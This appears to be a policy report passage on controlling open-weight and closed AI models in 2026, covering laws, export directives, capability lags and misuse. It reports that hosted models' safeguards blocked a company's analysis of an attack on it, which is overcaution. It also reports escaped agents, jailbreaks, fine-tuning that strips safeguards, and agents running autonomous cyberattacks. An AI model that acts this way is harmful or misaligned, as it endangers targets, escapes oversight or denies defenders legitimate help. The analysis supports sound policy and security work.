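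Three proposals in Congress would also let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing any advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and let a federal agency limit how fast models improve, although most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards.

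A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The word "match" makes this definition wide, and a court might have to decide whether it already covers some models on sale. The clause on easy modification could matter especially for open weights. The bill would also direct the United States to seek agreements abroad against superintelligence, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office.

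The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks slowing down is not enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the sensible response is to stop the car, and that Amodei has offered to slow from 90 km/h to about 85. He mainly criticizes Anthropic's voluntary version of the speed limit, which lasts 14 days.

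These stronger demands apply to closed models as well as open ones. Sanders's ban would stop Anthropic from building a superintelligent model even if the model never left the company's computers. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the announcement cited the July attack by OpenAI's escaped agents, which did not require published weights.

### Amodei's commercial interest

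Amodei leads Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and whose shares had been trading for less than two weeks when the November plan appeared. Safety rules can favour large companies, which can more easily afford the tests and the lawyers. The plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

Amodei replies that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would protect American companies from competition, and that this was never the goal. Parts of the plan would clearly burden Anthropic, since a regulator could stop its training runs and compliance with the new rules would not shield it from lawsuits. The argument for control also doesn't depend on Amodei's sincerity. Sanders has no closed model to sell, and many of the researchers who worked with Seger came from universities and non-profit institutes.

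The commercial interest is a good reason to look closely at how the tests would work. Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, which would protect many small developers. But suppose a frontier model could pass only if its safeguards survived further training by a hostile user. A company that hosts its model could meet that requirement by not selling fine-tuning or by monitoring it closely. A developer of open weights would need safeguards that nobody could train away. The test could therefore keep most open frontier models off the market, even if its rules were the same for both kinds of model.

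## What governments control today and what they cannot reach

A test that favours closed models is still hypothetical, and in 2026 the United States did almost the opposite. In nine weeks it forced two closed models off the market, delayed a third and set up a review that excludes open models. It published few of its rules or reasons. China and the European Union combine openness and control differently. All three governments have power over companies in their jurisdiction, but much less over model weights that are already public or come from abroad.

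### The executive order of 2 June

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June, mainly out of concern about computer security. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this announcement triggered the order.

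Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their cyber abilities. The developer of such a model can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", and can help the government choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and one clause bars using this part of the order to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

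The president relied on the general authority of the office and cited no statute that would allow the government to license AI. Without such a statute, compulsory licensing would quickly fail in court, according to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*.

The 30 days in the order end when trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no date for anyone else to get it. Some news coverage, including ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), instead described a review of up to a month before public release. The order also does not define "trusted partner." The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined, and that the scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to take part.

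### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations doing defensive security work could use it. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

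The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has used such notices fairly regularly to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the June letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule about exports that might serve military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

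Commerce stretched both grounds by applying a rule about certain countries to every foreigner and by treating the use of a model over the internet as an export of the model. A French student in Boston who asks Fable a question receives an answer, but not the model's weights or code. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, argues that such access is probably not a "release" of technology in the legal sense. Commerce had taken a similar view of cloud software in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that the department did not already have that power.

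Commerce could reply that Fable's answers amount to technology because a rival can train its own model on enough of them. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with ordinary software. A skilled programmer can partly reconstruct source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada made related arguments in a lawsuit on 23 June.

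The letter gave no specific reason for the restriction, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later traced the restriction to a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company gave the exploit task to eight other models and that all of them could do it, including Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's line of open-weight models.

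Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If it is right, the jailbreak added almost no risk, and the government had blocked an ability that people could get from a rival's model. Officials may have been more worried about what the next jailbreak would make possible. Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of harmful tasks.

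The government published neither the letter nor its reasons, but Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June. Two days later, members of the House of Representatives wrote to Commerce to ask which powers it was relying on and how it had evaluated the models (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

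Commerce lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it allowed a list of trusted organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5. On 30 June it dropped the licence requirement for both models, which had been offline for 18 days. Lutnick publicly explained that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

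Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. The company promised the government early access to its models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary standard for the industry. It said these promises were partly existing work and partly new proposals, so it is unclear to what extent they were conditions for getting the models back.

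For those 18 days, the United States government controlled two models in the full sense of the term. The directive worked because Anthropic held the only authorised copies and could switch them off.

### OpenAI's limited preview

On 26 June, the day of Commerce's first retreat, OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 to the public. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials but not with the public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change as "bad news".

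The government used no legal power here. OpenAI called the preview a short-term step while it worked with the administration on the framework that the June order required. It did not describe any particular danger in GPT-5.6. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress considers this a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. OpenAI had just seen a rival lose two models and had good reason to fear the same treatment. But the company also wanted a say in the coming framework, and the delay lasted only 12 days. Its compliance is evidence of pressure, but does not show what the government would have done if OpenAI had refused.

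### The August framework

On 4 August officials showed the finished framework to leading companies at the White House. The administration decided not to publish it, so almost everything known about it comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop*, it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but defines neither condition clearly. A company can submit such a model for a review of up to 30 days before release. During the review, the company would store the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who uses it and limit its own employees' access.

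The limit on employees could matter a great deal because developers use unreleased models for their own work. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, describes this internal use as a blind spot in many earlier proposals.

The framework is based on the June order, so the government still cannot compel a company to submit a model. The framework is meant to find cyber and other national security risks before release. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document was still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology-policy group, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the test but saw none for hiding how the programme works. The public also doesn't know who the trusted partners are.

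The framework exempts open models and explicitly does not restrict them after release. One possible reason is that the scheme depends on cooperation. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that "this was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models. That explains why the framework cannot reach Moonshot, but not why it exempts American open models, whose developers could easily have taken part. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested another motive to Axios, saying the administration seemed more afraid of an oligopoly of closed developers than of Chinese competition.

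Nolan found that some open developers worry the exemption could hurt them, because customers may prefer a closed model that the government appears to have approved. An August article in Tech Policy Press objects to the exemption on safety grounds. It opposes a ban on open models, but argues that their ordinary use carries foreseeable risks and that publishing weights should not excuse a developer from reducing those risks.

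The exemption may not last. According to Mitchell, officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open models. By early December the administration had announced no such change, but officials could amend the framework without telling the public while it was unpublished. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered.

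The administration's public actions after August pointed away from controls on weights. In November the Commerce Department formally abolished the export category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This changed little in practice, since the department had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule that created the category.

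### Open weights under Chinese rules

China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for "open source and openness" at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. He then spoke about awareness of risk and keeping AI secure and controllable, and closed with a call for better measures against loss of control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks some observers misread the speech as a decision to support open weights regardless of the risk. China's 2023 rules on generative AI pair the same two goals, giving equal emphasis to development and security.

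China's rules mainly govern services offered to the public there. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment, register its algorithm with the authorities, and obey political content rules. Someone in Brazil who downloads the same company's weights and runs them at home has no such duties, though the model may still have been trained to avoid certain subjects.

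Webster sees clear benefits for China in this arrangement. Open models make Chinese technology part of daily work around the world and may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. Publishing a model also helps a startup that is short of chips, because it doesn't need enough computers to serve every user itself. Open models also put pressure on American competitors' prices.

The Chinese government could stop a release "whether through legal or other means", Webster writes. Webster infers that officials did not regard DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as unacceptable risks, but they may change their minds. Webster thinks a revolt by dissidents using open models is unlikely to be the reason, because the state already watches Chinese networks closely and the largest models can need millions of dollars of hardware. A cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more plausible reason.

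Chinese developers therefore release open models with the state's permission, even if no official has signed a licence. Users who count on new versions of Kimi or DeepSeek depend on officials in Beijing to keep allowing their release.

### The European Union's partial exemption

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, normally requires the developer of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53 lifts the first two duties, but not the others, if the developer publishes the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence that lets others use, change and redistribute the model.

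This exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetical operations. The developer of such a model must test it (including with simulated attacks), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties are the same for open and closed models. The developer doesn't need permission to release the model, but the European Commission can later order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026.

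The threshold depends on how much computing a developer used, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A common estimate of training operations is

6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each fragment of text and *D* is the number of fragments it trains on. Many recent models use only a small share of their weights at a time. Beam, an open-weight model released in October by the American startup Reflection AI, has 501 billion weights but uses about 23 billion at once, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. By this estimate, a model of that design could train on about 72 trillion fragments before crossing the threshold. Alibaba reported using 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025. Later training by trial and error adds to the total, and the Commission can also designate a model below the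 threshold, so efficient models do not escape automatically.

The Commission could make a European developer take down its weights and could bar a foreign developer from offering a model in Europe, but neither step would delete copies people had already downloaded.

### Copies and foreign releases

Those copies are easy to hide. A model of Beam's size takes up about 500 gigabytes at one byte per weight. At half that precision, it takes up about 250 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary portable drive. A state that wanted to remove every copy would have to search private computers, and it could never be sure it had found them all.

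American export law is poorly suited to controlling published model weights because it generally does not cover software that is already widely distributed. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, this exception might help Anthropic, but it fits published weights better because anyone can obtain them. Controls can still help at certain points, such as the supply of chips, as Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

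The US Commerce Department could order Anthropic to withhold a model, but it has no such power over Moonshot, a Chinese company. A treaty would help only if China agreed to restrict its own companies, and China now benefits from their open releases.

### Distillation

A developer can also use a closed model's answers to copy some of its abilities without access to its weights. To copy its programming skill, for example, the developer could open many accounts, send millions of programming problems, and train its own model to produce similar answers, preferably using the reasoning behind them as well. The new model would not contain the original's weights and might be worse at tasks the questions did not cover. But its developer could publish it, and the original's safeguards need not carry over.

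On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is a common technique and not itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict its use for building competitors. In July talks with the United States, Chinese officials had defended it as standard practice, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

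Developers everywhere use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models, but that does not excuse a company that breaks a contract or opens false accounts to copy someone else's. Of the two governments, one has reason to overstate the amount of copying and the other to understate it, because this affects how much credit Chinese engineers deserve.

Distillation also affects how well government control of closed models could work. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. If so, tighter limits on access to American models would slow the open models that follow them. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called distillation one factor among several. If they are right, the same limits would have a smaller effect.

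Companies have begun to defend themselves against copying. According to CTB with Zhou Zhou, Anthropic described measures in October that hide more of its models' reasoning, detect bulk copying, and ban or charge suspected copiers. The company says these measures cut how much reasoning outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 per cent. A determined copier might still collect the old amount by sending 10 to 100 times as many requests, but that would be much more expensive and more likely to be detected. The copier could also move to a provider with weaker defences, so Anthropic wants other companies to adopt similar measures.

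Such defences also flag innocent users. Anthropic puts its detector's false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent. If that rate applied to accounts, a service with 100 million honest customers could wrongly flag up to 100,000 of them. A government could reduce distillation further by allowing only vetted organisations to use the best models, as one briefly did with Mythos 5, but most of the public would then lose access to them too.

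### What a ban could act on

A government that wanted to ban powerful open-weight models could restrict developers, hosting sites, cloud providers, chips and its own purchases.

**Developers.** A government can prevent a domestic developer from releasing a model if it issues an order before the weights are public. In the United States, such an order might conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but proposes building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme regardless. In a 1965 ruling on film licensing, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and to defend a refusal in court. A similar rule for weights would make a secret letter like the one of 12 June hard to justify.

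A milder rule could let developers publish weights to Americans only. They would then have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would destroy the core of open access, according to an article in Just Security on export controls. The rule would also do little about misuse in the United States.

The larger problem is that a domestic ban leaves foreign developers free to release their models. Universities, startups and governments that cannot afford to build their own models would still want open ones, and according to another article in Just Security, they would turn to Chinese models if American ones disappeared. This objection is strongest when the Chinese alternative is about as capable as the banned model. If an American developer planned to release an open model far ahead of any Chinese one, blocking the release would keep a new ability from becoming openly available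 for some time.

**Hosting sites.** Hugging Face is an American company, so a US court could order it to remove a model. That would stop many casual users, but others could use a site such as ModelScope, which Alibaba runs in China, or the file-sharing networks that carried Meta's LLaMA in 2023. A hosting site would also struggle to recognise a banned model if someone renamed it and altered its weights.

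**Cloud providers.** Most users of the largest models rent hardware or go through a hosting company, so a government can do much to limit ordinary business use by regulating these providers. According to Axios, the Trump administration considered an order in 2025 that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breach. Few companies would accept unlimited liability for a model they had not built, so the order could have worked much like a ban.

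Control through cloud providers would be less effective against customers who rent bare machines and install their own software. The provider does not normally know which model such a customer is running and would have to inspect private files to find out. A criminal group could also rent machines in another country or buy its own. This form of control also weakens over time, because each improvement in efficiency lets a model run on cheaper equipment.

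**Chips.** Commerce's November rule is meant to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies outside China. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. That amount is 12 million on the department's scale of chip performance, equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023 that scores about 15,800. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where Commerce fears that buyers will pass chips on.

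This could slow the training of future Chinese models, which takes thousands of chips for weeks or months. It does nothing about models that already exist, which need far fewer chips to run. Chinese companies can also use chips made in China or train more efficiently. A shortage may even encourage open release because, as Webster argues, a company that cannot serve its users has more to gain from letting them run the model themselves.

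**Public procurement.** The easiest control for a government is to refuse to use a model itself. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in the House on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese AI models, including in software other companies have built on them. The Senate's defence bill would ban the models of ten Chinese developers from the Department of Defense. Neither had become law when CTB with Zhou Zhou described them in mid-October.

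These bills could have effects well beyond the government. A software company that sells to both the Pentagon and private customers may prefer to drop Chinese models rather than maintain two versions of its product. The Senate bill would also cover "derivative models", which take their weights or training outputs substantially from a banned model. Fine-tuned copies are often easy to trace because their developers name the original. Distilled models are much harder to trace because they have their own weights, and the evidence may lie in training records that only the developer holds. Procurement rules also do not constrain someone who uses a model to attack a hospital and sells nothing to the government.

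## Misuse for cyberattacks and biological weapons

Stopping a criminal from using a model to attack a hospital requires keeping the most dangerous models out of reach or surrounding them with safeguards. Government control can keep a model on its developer's computers, where safeguards work best. It can also delay the release of an equally capable model that is free to download. Open release gives up these protections but lets more defenders get the model.

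### Safeguards before and after publication

A company that hosts a model can monitor its customers and quickly repair a safeguard after someone defeats it. Once a model is published, it keeps only the safeguards that were trained into it.

Casper and colleagues think that enough further training can undo the safeguards of any model, so developers can only hope to make removing them too burdensome for most people. They report that users have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can also erode safeguards, so a company that adapts a model for customer service may weaken them without noticing.

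In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude models and on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.AI launched in August. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards switched on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI. Their result for Claude applies only to the techniques they tried, and Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards in June.

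Testers with less at stake agree about the open model, however. GLM-5.3 did not refuse any of the offensive tasks set by the security firm Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In practice, then, an attacker can use all of a leading open-weight model's capabilities. The extent of those capabilities depends on how far the model trails the closed ones.

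### The capability lag

The most detailed measurement of this lag is in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It covers two open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. For each, AISI looked for the closed model that had performed about as well and compared the release dates.

The first part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a software flaw or working out what an unfamiliar program does. AISI sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen require a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 require roughly one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten years, and 8 require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt. GLM-5.2,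 released in June, did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second part tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack by itself. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model even when it was released.

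AISI concluded that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber ability. For models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a lag of six to ten months.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus, although a weak model may fail at the same step every time. On narrow tasks that both models in each pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek cost $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ.

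The study has several limits. Its simulated networks had no human defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI used only a few of these networks and considers their results weaker evidence than those from the 70 tasks. When a model stalled, the testers could not tell whether it lacked a hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan. They also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The results apply only to cyber ability, not to biology.

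### Tests after July

Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 together. CAISI (2026) reported that it was better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best closed models. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, GLM-5.2 24 per cent and the top American models 76.2 per cent on average, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The most serious result is making the target run any code the attacker chooses. The top American models achieved this for about 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

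On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the top American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven out of ten.

A one-in-ten success rate can still be dangerous, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, seven attempts would give a 52 per cent chance of at least one success. On a real network, failed attempts might alert somebody, so this estimate suits a small firm whose network nobody monitors better than it suits a bank.

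The testers switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full ability. A member of the public would use those models with the safeguards on, whereas Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Two stronger open-weight models followed. One of them, GLM-5.3, completed 3 of the 13 multi-stage attacks in Irregular's test at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 attacks in a similar test. In Anthropic's own test, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts and Mythos in 14 per cent.

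Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old ones. Martin (2026) reports the results in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. On the easiest network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither completed the hardest network, though OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both had. Ten attempts are too few to rank Kimi and Mythos 5, but enough to show that they are similarly capable. Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42.

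Estimates of the lag vary with the test:

| Open-weight model | Test | Lag in cyber ability |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, 70 narrow tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | US government estimate, reported by AsiaOne | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI, new simulated networks | About 5 months from Mythos 5 to the published weights |

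The lag has stayed roughly the same since July, but the models that become public at the end of it are much more capable. In June the United States barred foreigners from using Mythos 5, and by November anyone could download a model about as good at breaking into these networks. If the June order had stayed in force, it could have kept this ability from foreign attackers for about five months. It would have achieved less than that, because Anthropic was already limiting Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders. An American ban on open-weight releases would not have delayed the downloadable model, because its developer, Moonshot, is Chinese.

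### What a few months are worth

A lag before attackers get a similar model helps only if defenders use the better model to find flaws, and the software's owners fix them and install the fixes in that time. Anthropic tried to make this happen in April by giving an early version of Mythos only to trusted organisations, through Project Glasswing. These organisations found more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

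Repairs were much slower. Aspen Digital, a technology-policy programme, tracked the flaws that Anthropic found by scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged about 23,000 possible flaws, of which 1,587 turned out to be real and serious. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 of these to the software's maintainers, and they had repaired 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

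Anthropic had announced the model about seven weeks earlier. At 75 repairs every seven weeks, maintainers would need about 11 months to repair all 530 flaws. They would finish about 35 per cent of them in four months and about 60 per cent in seven. At twice that pace, they would finish in under six months, within a seven-month lag but not a four-month one. The real pace was probably faster, because many of the reports were still new in May. But maintainers had not yet been told about two-thirds of the serious flaws.

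A repair also protects nobody until users install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw is. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this with GLM-5.3 and the Firefox browser in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. Mozilla publishes repairs to Firefox before it sends them to users. In that interval, the model autonomously used the published repairs to work out how to attack six recent versions of the browser, with about $1,000 of computing. An attacker could have read a victim's files and stolen saved passwords just by getting the victim to open a web page.

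In this case the capability lag did not protect Firefox users, even though someone had already found and fixed the flaws. A software company can remedy this by shortening the interval, which requires no decision about model weights. Many organisations are also slow to repair flaws. According to Aspen Digital, the median time to fully repair flaws that criminals are known to be exploiting has risen from 32 days to 43. Attackers now typically exploit a flaw less than a day after it becomes public.

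Four extra months are therefore valuable to a large company that can test and install a repair within a week, but almost useless to a hospital that updates its systems once a year. A government that restricts models to gain time has to use that time to help such hospitals, and Aspen Digital thinks the American government has concentrated on the restrictions instead.

### Open models for defence

Supporters of open release reply that defenders need these models too. Their best example is the July break-in at Hugging Face. The company tried to analyse the attack with hosted frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, presumably because records of an attack look much like preparations for one. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead. A blocked request can do much more harm during a break-in than in ordinary work.

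Z.AI makes a broader version of this argument. It wants small security teams and the developers of open-source software to have advanced defensive tools that a few closed developers would otherwise control, Baptista and Chen reported. It also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

A closed regime could meet part of this need by approving defenders in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them. Commerce did something similar on 26 June, when it let a list of trusted organisations resume using Mythos 5. The open regime still has an advantage here, because a list favours organisations that officials or developers already know, and a small clinic may not discover that it needs to be on the list until someone has attacked it.

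It is harder to say whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, adds that an attacker needs only one success while a defender must cover every weakness. Experts in an early poll cited in that paper leaned towards the view that attackers gain more, at least in the short term.

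The repair figures support Papadatos for now. Giving everyone a better tool for finding flaws doesn't help much when there are too few people to repair them. This could change if models become good at writing, testing and installing repairs, because defenders have full access to their own systems and can work on them openly.

### Documented attacks

Criminals and states also misuse closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes further cases from December 2025 to August 2026, all involving the less powerful Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, which it attributes to their stronger safeguards, but those models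 were also newer and Mythos had few users.

Attackers have used open-weight models as well. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malicious software that got its commands from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, and linked it to a Russian state group. The software reached Qwen through Hugging Face's online service, so the hosting company could in principle have cut it off. It could not have cut off a group that ran its own copy. Casper and colleagues report that, outside hacking, altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual abuse images of children.

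Some of the evidence on the newest open-weight models shows interest in misuse but does not document an attack. For example, a security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

Aspen Digital lists three other cases from 2026 but does not identify the models, so their type is unclear. In May, Google's threat researchers stopped an attacker who they believed had used AI to help develop the attack method. In July, the security firm Sysdig reported what it considered the first ransomware attack that an AI agent had carried out from start to finish. When its attack code failed, the agent rewrote it in 31 seconds. The same week, the incident response firm Sygnia described an attacker who used AI agents to work faster than any one person could.

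Counting publicly reported cases of misuse can't show whether open or closed models are more dangerous. Anthropic can see how customers use its models and publishes some of what it finds. Nobody can monitor a model running on a criminal's own computer in the same way, and investigators may learn which model was used only if they seize the machine. The public record will therefore overrepresent closed models, even if attackers prefer open ones.

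Hosting let Anthropic notice the group's 2025 campaign, close the accounts and warn the victims, though it did not stop the group from attacking about 30 organisations. Anthropic did this without a government licence, so the campaign is evidence for hosting rather than for government control.

### Biological weapons

The best-known attempt to estimate the biological risk of an open-weight model before release is OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss, by Wallace and colleagues. They assumed that a capable adversary would alter the model, so they did so themselves. They trained gpt-oss-120b to be as good as they could make it at biology, with access to a web browser, and separately at hacking. They then compared the trained models with OpenAI's closed o3 model and other open-weight models.

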